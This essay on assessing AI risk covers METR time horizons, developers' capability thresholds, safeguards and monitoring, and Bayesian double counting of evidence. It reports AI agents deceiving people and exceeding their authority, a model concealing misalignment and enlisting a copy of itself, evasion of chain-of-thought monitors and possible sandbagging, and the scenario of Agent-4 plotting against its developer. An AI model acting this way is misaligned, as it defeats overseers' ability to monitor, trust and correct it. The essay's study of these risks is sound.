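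Comparing a model with the state of the art also works only if the state of the art is safe. Even if each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, the increases can add up to cross a dangerous threshold. The comparison therefore needs a separate assessment of the best existing models as a fixed reference point. METR had published one, its *Frontier Risk Report*, the month before.

### Developers' own thresholds

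Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates models on several kinds of dangerous capability, including AI self-improvement, using a High threshold and a Critical one above it. OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High on self-improvement in November 2025, and METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach Critical. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated all three models in that family below High as well. Yet an OpenAI researcher had already used GPT-5.6 Sol to post-train the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Post-training is the later stage of training that shapes a finished model. The Decoder described the researcher's prompt as fairly underspecified, though it covered the training settings, the choice of chips and how to verify the run.

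The rating changed four months later with OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November. Its main finding on self-improvement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the High threshold. GPT-6.2 Sol does not meet it.

The tests behind this rating measure pieces of research work directly:

- finding out why an experiment at OpenAI failed, from its code and logs;
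- writing a small program that runs a calculation faster than a reference version on an OpenAI chip;
- cutting the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy;
- improving an already trained model within a fixed budget;
- building models for machine-learning competitions.

None of these is a time horizon. OpenAI also reports its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives a general view of the trend. Mowshowitz points out that Astra and Sol score almost the same on it but fall on opposite sides of the High threshold. The index may be too coarse to locate a threshold for a specific ability, or the two models may differ less than their ratings suggest. Mowshowitz thinks the five tests give an incomplete picture on their own but are good enough when combined with the company's experience of using the models.

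Some harms don't require a long horizon. OpenAI's card describes how a model could corrupt research that later decisions depend on by altering evaluation code, generating unsuitable training data or giving researchers misleading accounts of experiments. These actions can look ordinary and cause no immediate damage. A person could change one line of an evaluation script in minutes, so a two-hour horizon would not rule out a model doing the same, although doing it unnoticed is much harder.

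This is why sabotage needs its own assessment. Anthropic has published a sabotage risk report, which METR reviewed, and METR had also considered sabotage in its work on GPT-5. METR left general sabotage out of its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max assessment because it was struggling to decide which kinds to cover, and because a convincing answer might need much closer cooperation with the developer. METR's reassurance about that model therefore applies only to the two harms for which a time horizon is most informative.

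### A test that AISI expected to last

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem with cybersecurity. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network meant to be its hardest hacking test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The 5 hours 18 minutes is the agent's running time, not its time horizon.

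If an assessor had used Zero Energy as a proxy task, the inability argument would have looked strong in July 2026, when the best model in the GPT-5.6 family could not solve the test. By November the argument would have failed, because GPT-6 Astra had already solved the test in every run it finished.

This jump can happen even while the average horizon grows smoothly. GPT-5's results on two-hour tasks showed that a model's success rate on a single task can be close to 0% or close to 100%, so a modest improvement can take a model from almost never solving a task to almost always solving it. The average trend gives an assessor little warning of when that will happen for the task that matters.

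The test met one of the conditions for a good inability argument, because AISI ran the models without the guardrails that OpenAI adds to its public versions. AISI also stressed that the results show only the minimum the models can do. One simulated network cannot show how the models would perform against real companies, but the result led the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to advise organizations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

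### What replaces an inability argument

When a model may be able to cause a harm, the safety argument has to rely on the other two terms in the formula, the probability that the model tries and the probability that it gets past the safeguards if it does. Suppose P(able) rises from 1% to 100%. P(able) alone used to limit the risk to 1%, and it no longer sets any limit. But if the model has a 1% chance of trying and a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards when it tries, the risk is 0.1%, well below the earlier limit.

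A short horizon can be enough to support a claim of safety, at least for harms that require long and difficult work. A long horizon removes that support, but it isn't evidence about whether the model would try to do harm. It doesn't fully establish that the model could do harm either, because test results overstate what agents can do in messier settings. Concluding that a model is dangerous because its horizon is long requires assuming the values of the other two terms.

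OpenAI's safety case for cybersecurity, for example, rests on safeguards. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that only a group of testers would initially have access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities, and it described monitoring that could stop potentially unauthorized activity. For GPT-6.2 Astra's self-improvement rating, the company says it has expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened the containment of models during internal training and testing.

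METR examined all three terms in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of agents inside leading AI companies. On ability, it found that agents could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. In MirrorCode, a benchmark METR built with Epoch AI, agents recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, and they complete some tasks that would take people weeks. Agents were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary. They could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but METR found that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

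This finding is consistent with METR's November 2025 assessment, which was about agents surviving independently in the outside world. It shows how much the conclusion of an inability argument depends on which harm the argument starts from. Agents in early 2026 were probably too weak to sustain themselves against serious opposition, but possibly strong enough to run without permission inside a company for a while.

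The evidence on motive was mixed. Agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish hard tasks or appear to finish them, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. It based these judgments mostly on real incidents, including ones that companies reported privately, and gave little weight to propensity benchmarks or staged demonstrations of misalignment.

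To test the safeguards, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes. For current models, the equivalent of those notes is the written reasoning, or chain of thought, that they need for hard problems, so METR concluded that such models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors.

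That conclusion holds only while a model's reasoning remains readable and honest, so good behaviour is hard to interpret as evidence. In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. OpenAI had detected and reported this, which METR took as a reassuring sign that the company could catch worse tendencies. METR said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. METR had some reason to worry, because OpenAI had reported an incident in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

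METR's argument is a sensible warning about how to read clean results, but it would be a poor rule on its own because a developer that fixed its model's behaviour would get no credit. To tell a well-behaved model from one that hides its misbehaviour, assessors need other evidence, such as how the developer trained the model and whether its monitors catch planted examples of misbehaviour.

The GPT-6.2 results increase the need for that other evidence. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's findings that Astra shows more signs of recognizing tests than its predecessor and is better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. He suspects it also held back in the biological tests, where its scores slipped slightly. An outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements in that area. Sandbagging could explain the disagreement, but so could noise or a difference between the tests. If Mowshowitz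 is right, however, the problem also affects inability arguments, because a low score would no longer be good evidence that a model is weak.

Anyone who can run a public model on a set of tasks can estimate its time horizon, but checking its propensity and safeguards requires more than that. METR says a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether a model is merely getting better at evading its monitors, because that takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

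## When may one measurement raise two beliefs?

A falling barometer is a reason to expect both a storm and that the ferry will stay in port, because ferries don't sail in storms. It is not a mistake to draw both conclusions from one reading. METR's trend can work the same way. If time horizons are growing quickly, a reader may reasonably expect AI to take over AI research sooner, and may also think loss of control more likely.

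One piece of evidence can bear on any number of beliefs. Double counting means updating the same belief twice on one piece of evidence, as if it were two. To tell whether an update is double counting, a reader needs to work out what causes what and then do some arithmetic.

### What causes what

The barometer doesn't cause the storm. A drop in air pressure causes both, which makes it their common cause. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach studied this pattern in a book that came out in 1956, after his death, and he gave a name to its main feature. In his terms, C "screens off" A from B when

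P(B | A and C) = P(B | C)

where the vertical bar means "given". Once someone knows that the pressure has dropped, the barometer makes no further difference to the chance of a storm. If the barometer is broken and shows no change, the storm is just as likely.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), Reichenbach recognized two causal structures that typically produce screening off. These are a common cause and a chain in which A affects B only through C. In a chain, for example, how people with HIV caught the virus should make no difference to their chance of developing AIDS.

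The argument about time horizons contains both structures. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, represented such arguments as networks, in which arrows mark direct dependencies and conditional probabilities give their strength. Here a simple network has four parts:

measured trend (E) ← pace of AI progress → early automation of AI research (T) → loss of control (L)

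Fast AI progress makes the time horizons METR measures rise steeply, and it also makes AI more likely to take over the work of AI research by some early date. That in turn makes loss of control more likely, since people would then oversee much less of the work.

Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. There is no arrow from E to T because a chart of AI progress doesn't generally cause research to be automated. METR's chart is a partial exception because it helped prompt calls for a slowdown. If governments acted on those calls, a steep curve could delay the automation it seems to predict, and the network would need another arrow. There is also no direct arrow from the pace of progress to L, so in this version the pace affects loss of control only through automation.

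With these assumptions, the probability of any combination of the four is a product:

P(pace, E, T, L) = P(pace) · P(E | pace) · P(T | pace) · P(L | T)

If each part has two possible values, specifying all 16 combinations one by one would take 15 separate probabilities. The product takes seven because of what the encyclopedia calls the Markov condition, under which a variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything except its own effects.

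### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. They are not estimates of how likely any of these events is.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that AI progress is fast and a 60% chance that it is slow. The reader also believes the following:

| | If progress is fast | If progress is slow |
|---|---|---|
| METR measures a steep trend (E) | 80% | 30% |
| AI research is automated early (T) | 70% | 20% |

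Before the reader sees METR's result, the probability of early automation is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%. Loss of control has a probability of 30% if automation comes early and 10% if it doesn't, so its prior probability is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 18%.

METR then reports a steep trend. How far this should move the reader depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. For the hypothesis that progress is fast, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

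odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds of fast progress rise from 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 to 1.78, a probability of 64%. The probability of early automation is then 0.64 × 0.7 + 0.36 × 0.2 = 52%, and the probability of loss of control is 0.52 × 0.3 + 0.48 × 0.1 = 20.4%.

| Belief | Before E | After E | Likelihood ratio of E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress is fast | 40% | 64% | 2.67 |
| Early automation | 40% | 52% | 1.63 |
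| Loss of control | 18% | 20.4% | 1.17 |

The same observation is fairly strong evidence about the pace of progress and very weak evidence about loss of control. It loses strength at each arrow, because fast progress doesn't guarantee early automation and early automation doesn't guarantee loss of control. Whenever T screens off E from L, the last step follows a simple rule:

change in P(L) = [P(L | T) − P(L | not T)] × change in P(T)

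Here the estimated risk of losing control rises by 0.2 × 12 percentage points, or 2.4 points. A reader who fully accepts METR's result and thinks automation triples the risk should still raise their estimate only a little.

### Using the trend a second time

Suppose the reader reaches 20.4%, then decides that such a steep trend is alarming in itself and applies the likelihood ratio of 1.17 to loss of control again. The probability rises to 23%.

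The error is easy to miss because the result doesn't look absurd. If the reader knew for certain that progress was fast, the network would give loss of control a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 24%, so no evidence about the pace of progress can justify a higher figure. Using the trend a third time gives 25.9%, which exceeds that limit, and using it a tenth time gives 51%, although METR has reported only one result.

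Readers are more likely to count the same evidence twice when it appears in two documents than when they reread one chart. A reader may see a forecast that cites METR's trend, raise their probability of early automation, and raise their probability of loss of control to match. A month later the same reader opens a safety assessment, reads that horizons are growing fast, and raises their probability of loss of control again. The assessment may contain other evidence that justifies a rise, but the reader has already counted the trend.

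A reader can check for double counting by imagining they know for certain whether automation will come early. If the trend would then provide no further evidence about loss of control, it affects that belief only through automation, and the reader has already counted its effect there.

### Multiplying probabilities that are linked

Another mistake is to multiply the two probabilities to find the chance that both events happen. After METR's report, the probability of early automation is 52% and that of loss of control is 20.4%, which gives 10.6%. That is correct only if the events are independent given E. In the network, loss of control has a 30% chance when automation comes early, so the correct figure is 0.52 × 0.3 = 15.6%.

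| Outcome, given E | Correct | Treating T and L as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Early automation and loss of control | 15.6% | 10.6% |
| Early automation without loss of control | 36.4% | 41.4% |
| Loss of control without early automation | 4.8% | 9.8% |
| Neither | 43.2% | 38.2% |

*The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) describes the standard view that evidence from linked sources is partly redundant, so ignoring the link leads to overconfidence. Here, ignoring the link between early automation and loss of control understates the chance of both happening by about a third. It also doubles the estimated chance of losing control without early automation, which could lead a planner to prepare for the wrong situation. Someone planning for a world in which AI has already automated research should use a 30% risk of losing control, not 20.4%.

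The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through Reichenbach's example of the same pattern with numbers. The two lead actors in a travelling theatre company usually eat together. On 10% of nights their food is tainted, and each then has an 80% chance of falling ill. On other nights each has a 10% chance. Each actor is therefore ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but the true figure is 7.3%.

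In the theatre, the food accounts for the whole link, so on a night when everyone knows the food was bad, multiplying the two probabilities works again. Multiplying still fails for T and L when the pace of AI progress is known, because automation itself raises the risk of loss of control. If progress is certainly fast, early automation has a probability of 70% and loss of control 24%. The true chance of both is 21%, higher than the 16.8% that multiplying gives.

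### When two conclusions agree

A forecaster might announce that early automation has become more likely, and a safety assessor might separately announce the same about loss of control, both based on METR's trend. A listener who hasn't seen the trend may think that two experts working on different questions have confirmed each other.

The two announcements rest on one measurement, so the correct probabilities are still 64% for fast progress, 52% for early automation and 20.4% for loss of control. A listener who treats them as two separate measurements, each with a likelihood ratio of 2.67, would wrongly raise these to 83%, 61% and 22.3%. The agreement between the announcements adds no evidence, because anyone who put the measured trend through the network would have reached both conclusions.

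Pilditch and colleagues give the everyday example of two friends who both predict a thunderstorm. Their agreement seems more convincing than one friend's prediction until it turns out that both heard the same radio forecast. Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado warn that people who overlook the difference between dependent and independent evidence can set off a chain reaction of double counting.

In the theatre company example, the leading lady's illness raises the probability that the food was tainted from 10% to 47%. If the leading man is ill too, that corroborates the tainted food explanation and raises the probability to 88%, because his illness is a second effect of the food. But if two stagehands both report that the leading lady is ill, and nobody doubts the first report, the second leaves the probability at 47%.

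Sources are harder to trace when people share their conclusions without the evidence. Computer scientists ran into this problem with groups of programs that send one another probabilities. A program that receives two messages can't determine from the numbers alone whether they rest on the same observation. *Agent-Encapsulated Bayesian Networks and the Rumor Problem* (2010) calls the resulting double counting the "rumor problem". Readers of a published probability of loss of control face the same problem if it comes without a list of what went into it.

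Sources can also be linked in ways that call for different treatment. Pilditch and colleagues distinguish three links that can make reports agree: shared evidence, shared background (such as two doctors with similar training), and direct communication, in which one source tells the other what to think. The researchers report that people without special training tend to miss the redundancy in shared evidence but seem to judge shared backgrounds more accurately. Two analysts with the same training provide roughly one piece of evidence if they study the same data. If they study separate data, they provide two, though both may make the same mistake.

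Most real cases fall in between. Say the safety assessor also ran a separate test, whose result would be 1.5 times as likely if progress were fast as if it were not. Anyone who already knows about METR's trend should count only that test as new evidence from the assessor's announcement. The probability of fast progress then rises from 64% to 73%, early automation to 56% and loss of control to 21.3%. These increases are much smaller than those the listener who counted two full measurements would get.

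### When the pace matters in itself

So far, the pace of progress has affected loss of control only through early automation. It might also matter directly, for instance because faster progress would leave overseers less time to find faults. The network then needs another arrow, from the pace of progress to L, and four probabilities for loss of control in place of two:

| Chance of loss of control | If progress is fast | If progress is slow |
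|---|---|---|
| With early automation | 35% | 20% |
| Without early automation | 15% | 8% |

METR's report still raises the probability of early automation from 40% to 52%, but it now raises the probability of loss of control from 17.8% to 22.3%, an increase of 4.5 points instead of 2.4.

The extra movement is justified if the direct effect is real. The reader still uses the trend only once, to raise the probability of fast progress from 40% to 64%, and the other changes follow from that update. But the trend now affects the estimate of loss-of-control risk both through automation and through the direct effect, so it still matters once the reader knows when automation will come. If the reader learned for certain that automation would come early, the risk in the first network would be 30% whatever METR had measured. In this one, it would be 30.5% for someone who hadn't seen the trend and 32.9%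 for someone who had.

Double counting took the reader past 20.4% to 23%, and the direct effect takes the reader to 22.3%, so nobody could tell from a final figure of about 23% which of the two had produced it. The reader therefore has to explain why fast progress would be dangerous even if automation came no earlier. The time-horizon trend can't show this, because it measures how fast horizons grow and not the effect of that growth on oversight.

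### If the measure might be faulty

The example also assumes that METR's trend is informative, which critics of the tasks and their timing dispute. The first network, without the direct effect, can include this doubt as a 30% chance that the measure is uninformative. An uninformative measure would show a steep trend half the time, whether progress is fast or slow.

The chance of seeing a steep trend becomes 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 71% if progress is fast, and 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 36% if it is slow. The likelihood ratio drops from 2.67 to 1.97. After METR's report, the probability of fast progress is 56.8%, of early automation 48.4%, and of loss of control 19.7%.

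A steep trend was equally likely from a working measure and a faulty one, so seeing it leaves the reader's 30% doubt about the measure unchanged. The probability of early automation is then 52% if the measure works and 40% if it doesn't, which gives 0.7 × 52% + 0.3 × 40% = 48.4% overall. If a faulty measure instead showed steep growth 90% of the time, a steep result would raise the doubt to 44%, and the probability of early automation would reach only 46.8%.

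Because one measurement raised both beliefs, doubt about it lowers both. Someone who dismisses METR's trend when discussing timelines can't then use it to argue that risk has risen, unless the tests are better evidence about risk than about timelines. They may be, because METR's automatically scored tasks are more like breaking into a computer system than like doing research. But the network would have to include that difference explicitly.

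If somebody proved METR's measure completely uninformative, the probability of early automation would go back to 40% and that of loss of control to 18%. Neither would fall further, because discrediting evidence for fast progress doesn't provide evidence for slow progress.

Pilditch and colleagues discuss a result by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann about whether to repeat a test with the same device or a different one. A different device is less likely to have the same fault. But when a device's reliability is unknown, repeated matching results from it can also suggest that it isn't just producing noise.

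The example shows both effects. Suppose a second measurement also shows a steep trend. If a faulty measure shows steep growth half the time, the probability of fast progress is 71.6% after repeating the same method and 72.2% after using a separate method with its own 30% chance of being faulty. If a faulty measure shows steep growth only 20% of the time, repeating the method gives the higher probability, 80.3% compared with 77.9%. Two steep results would then be unlikely from a faulty measure, so they are strong evidence that the method is sound. In both cases the second measurement has to be new, because a second article about the first one has no such effect.

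### Shared evidence is not entailment

One statement entails another if the first can't be true without the second being true. "AI will automate AI research by 2027" entails "AI will automate AI research by 2030". Anyone who gives the first a probability of 52% must give the second at least 52%.

Early automation and loss of control are not related in this way. In the example, a 52% chance of early automation goes with a 20.4% chance of loss of control, but the second number depends on what the reader thinks automation would do. If the reader put the chance of loss of control at 90% with early automation and 10% without it, METR's report would raise the overall chance from 42% to 51.6%. If the reader thought automation made no difference, the overall chance would stay at 10%. Two people can therefore agree about METR's trend and timelines and still disagree widely about risk.

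Entailment also passes along a chain, so if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C. Ordinary evidence doesn't always work this way. Roche and Shogenji point out in *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore* that E can support one hypothesis, and that hypothesis can support another, without E supporting the second. For example, being an academic philosopher makes someone more likely to have a doctorate, and having a doctorate makes someone more likely to be well paid, but it doesn't follow that being an academic philosopher makes someone more likely to be well paid.

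The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose fast progress frightened overseers into being much more careful. If progress is fast, the probability of loss of control might then be 20% with early automation and 5% without it. If progress is slow, it might be 30% with early automation and 15% without it. Early automation makes loss of control more likely in both cases, and METR's trend raises the probability of early automation. Yet the trend lowers the probability of loss of control from 17.0% to 16.4%, because it also raises the probability that overseers are careful, and this reduces the risk by more than early automation increases it.

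This cannot happen when T screens off E from L. In that case, if E supports T and T supports L, E must also support L. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2021), in *Screening off generalized*, trace the result to work by Ellery Eells and Elliott Sober in 1983 and by Shogenji in 2003, and conjecture that Reichenbach may already have known it. The first network meets the condition, so METR's trend must raise both beliefs there. Inferring "loss of control is more likely" from "automation is more likely" therefore depends on the arrows in the network as well as the strength of the links.

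Evidence can support one hypothesis without supporting another that the first entails. Roche and Shogenji describe a man at the zoo who sees what looks like a zebra. This supports the hypothesis that the animal is a zebra, which entails that it is not a cleverly disguised mule. But a disguised mule would look the same, so the sight also makes a disguised mule slightly more likely than before. An agent's pass on one of METR's tasks can work the same way. It supports the hypothesis that the agent did the task honestly, which entails that it didn't fool the scoring program. But an agent that had fooled the program would certainly have passed, so the pass also raises the probability of cheating. Distinguishing the two requires another check, such as reading the transcript.

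Definitions can also link two beliefs. The encyclopedia entry on the common cause principle describes a dartboard with one marked region inside another. A dart that hits the inner region must also hit the outer one, so the two hits are correlated without either causing the other. If someone defined early automation as AI doing research that people can no longer correct, it would overlap with loss of control. Evidence for one would then be evidence for part of the other, and the arrow from T to L would no longer represent a testable causal claim.

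The difference between a shared cause and a mere association matters when judging people's overall views. *Against a General Factor of Doom* (Heninger, 2022) starts from a survey of climate experts. Those who expected severe damage and had little confidence in current efforts were more opposed to geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, although one might expect them to be more open to it. Heninger guessed that they had answered from a general sense of doom. He suspected the same of AI safety researchers, whose views on timelines, the difficulty of controlling AI and governance seemed to him to move together. He had no good evidence for this, and acknowledged that some pairs of answers ought to be correlated. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the same title replied that many of the questions probe one underlying model, so someone who has such a model should be expected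 to give correlated answers.

The invented network shows how much correlation a shared model can justify. Suppose a group of people agree on all its other numbers and differ only in how likely they think fast progress is. Someone who puts fast progress at 10% should put early automation at 25% and loss of control at 15%, while someone who puts it at 90% should put them at 65% and 23%. The two beliefs are perfectly correlated across the group, without anyone being pessimistic or counting evidence twice. But between these two people, the probability of loss of control rises by only eight points, while that of early automation rises by forty. A member of the group who put early automation at 65% and loss of control at 60% would need another reason for the second figure, because no belief about the pace of progress could produce it.

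## Does faster progress make loss of control more likely, or only sooner?

The invented network includes the assumption that early automation triples the chance of losing control. Without an assumption like this, a steep trend changes when a disaster might happen but not how likely it is ever to happen.

Suppose someone thinks advanced AI has a 10% chance of ending in disaster, regardless of when it arrives. After seeing METR's trend, they raise their estimate of the chance that it arrives by 2035 from 50% to 80%. If any disaster would follow soon after arrival, the risk of disaster by 2035 rises from 5% to 8%. The risk of a disaster ever happening stays at 10%, assuming advanced AI would eventually arrive either way.

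Faster progress raises the eventual risk only if early arrival is more dangerous than late arrival. The table compares the 10% assumption with one in which the chance of disaster is 15% if advanced AI arrives by 2035 and 10% if it arrives later.

| Chance of disaster given advanced AI | Risk by 2035 | Risk ever |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, whenever it arrives | rises from 5% to 8% | stays at 10% |
| 15% by 2035, 10% later | rises from 7.5% to 12% | rises from 12.5% to 14% |

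If early arrival is more dangerous, the risk by 2035 rises by 4.5 points. Three of those points are risk that would otherwise have come after 2035, so the eventual risk rises by 1.5 points.

Public warnings are usually about the risk of losing control by a certain date. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland wrote that he seriously feared people could lose control of their future in as little as three months to a year. That fear is compatible with any view about how likely loss of control is eventually. The date also depends on which event the speaker means. Mowshowitz distinguishes the point at which human decisions can no longer change the outcome from the later point at which AIs are visibly in charge.

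Even if faster progress doesn't change the total risk of losing control, bringing that risk forward matters because it leaves less time to prepare. For example, a law that takes five years to pass can't prevent a disaster that happens in three.

### How speed could add to the risk

Advanced AI could arrive early and then improve slowly, or arrive late and improve very fast. The *AI 2027* team worries especially about fast improvement. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), their July 2026 plan calls for development to take perhaps a decade instead of a year, to give governments time to make policy and to make safety problems easier to manage. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox summarize the team's scenario for how this might happen, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the US and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

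Going from a time horizon of one working month to one working year takes 3.6 doublings, which would take roughly 13 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, compared with 25 months at the original doubling time of seven months. At the faster pace, people would have about half as long to notice a fault in one generation of models, find its cause and correct it before the next.

METR has called for independent investigations into the causes of serious AI incidents, and it acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. At the latest rate, the time horizon grows 1.8-fold in three months, so the findings of a three-month investigation would describe models that developers have already surpassed. A slower trend would leave more time for investigations, but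 it would not make anyone start one.

AI that speeds up its own development could shorten the time further. In *AI 2027*, a model called Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress in January 2027, and its successor Agent-4 later multiplies it by 70. A year's worth of progress would then take about five days, at least until ideas ran short. Lifland and colleagues put the real speed-up at Anthropic far lower, at roughly 1.7 times. AIs that do the research also shape the next generation, and Mowshowitz expects that the resulting systems would probably become more misaligned with each cycle.

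Faster progress could also lead people to delegate more work and check less of it. If Anthropic's staff really are 12 times as productive with AI, someone who spent all their time overseeing it would have five minutes to check work that would take an hour without AI. Even if they were only twice as productive, they would have just half an hour.

METR ran into this problem itself when it studied a July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. The three investigators had only six days at OpenAI, so they delegated most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

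The agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. For example, one agent described an act of deception without making clear that it was deceptive. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. METR thinks a person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but nobody could have read that much material in six days. More reliable models would make fewer honest mistakes, so people could safely check less for those, but greater reliability would not help against a model that was misleading them on purpose.

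### Can safety research keep up?

AI could also speed up alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) asked whether models that help to build their successors can give alignment researchers the same boost. The accompanying study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described human researchers as the bottleneck in alignment. Their AI agents did better than people at one open problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

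In August a follow-up study tried a wider range of problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in small open models, one at a time. The faults included deception, power seeking and giving in to users' mistaken beliefs. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried each one on the model for about half an hour. A separate program then measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

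share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks together. Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The agents reduced all ten faults, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. This result bears most directly on the hope that each generation of AI can help align the next.

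The agents' lead over human researchers is less impressive than it looks. Chen and colleagues gave 28 safety researchers up to eight hours each to devise methods. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six researchers' proposals closed 20% on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figures are for the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method against deception did only 20% better than the best human one.

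A more serious limit is that Chen and colleagues picked faults that benchmarks can already measure, so that a program could decide whether a fix worked. They contrast these with problems such as finding out what a model knows but does not reveal, where flawed human judgment could let an automated researcher's errors through. They did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks. Even on these well-defined problems, a monitor found cheating attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

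What matters for risk is how much AI speeds up safety work compared with everything else. Suppose AI makes progress in capabilities *a* times as fast and a given kind of safety work *s* times as fast. The amount of that safety work people finish before AI reaches any given level is then multiplied by

s / a

If *a* is 1.7, work that AI cannot speed up falls to 59% of what it would have been. AI may well speed up the correction of measurable faults by a factor of more than 1.7, but it probably won't do the same for passing laws or working out whether a model is hiding its aims. The agents do best at tasks that a program can score, like those in METR's tests, so a longer horizon is better evidence that AI will help with measurable faults than with hidden ones.

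### Would people let AI do the damage?

An AI can cause harm only through systems that people connect it to or that it breaks into. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for optimism on this point in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They think people can keep control of even very capable AI systems through familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and restricted access.

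The AI Futures Project replied later that year that people were already adopting AI faster than this, including in work where mistakes have serious consequences. It also doubted that such controls would work on systems far more capable than their overseers.

Events in 2026 give some support to each side. OpenAI limited access to GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities and shut down its training service after agents compromised its infrastructure. But it had to shut the service down because agents had already got past its existing controls. Slow adoption is also a much weaker safeguard inside AI companies, because their researchers already use agents heavily and automating AI research does not require hospitals or banks to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger for harms that depend on wide use of AI than for a loss of control that begins in a developer's own data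 centre.

Developers may also find it hard to slow down on their own. In a joint statement reprinted by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, senior figures from several leading AI companies say that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They also see a real risk that AI development will outpace people's ability to understand or control the results, and say that society may need the option to gain time.

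### One scenario with two endings

*AI 2027* combines these arguments in one story. In January 2027, the safety team at a fictional company, OpenBrain, finds that Agent-2 might be able to copy itself to outside servers and survive there, but does not know whether it would "want" to. By the autumn, Agent-4 is far more capable and is working against the company. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks, but could reward honesty only where someone could check it.

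A memo about the problem leaks, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. Some researchers want to stop, but others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The story then splits into two versions.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate and brings in outside researchers, who catch the copies telling contradictory lies. The company shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which speeds up research 20-fold instead of 70-fold. Safer-1 is also misaligned, but people can read its reasoning, so they would notice any substantial plotting. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps going. Rodriguez and Cox describe the outcomes of *AI 2027* as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, so keeping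 control of AI does not guarantee a good outcome.

Both endings have the same history of AI progress up to the vote, so nobody could use a METR chart drawn that day to tell which ending was coming. The endings differ because of how ten people vote and what the company then finds out about its model's goals.

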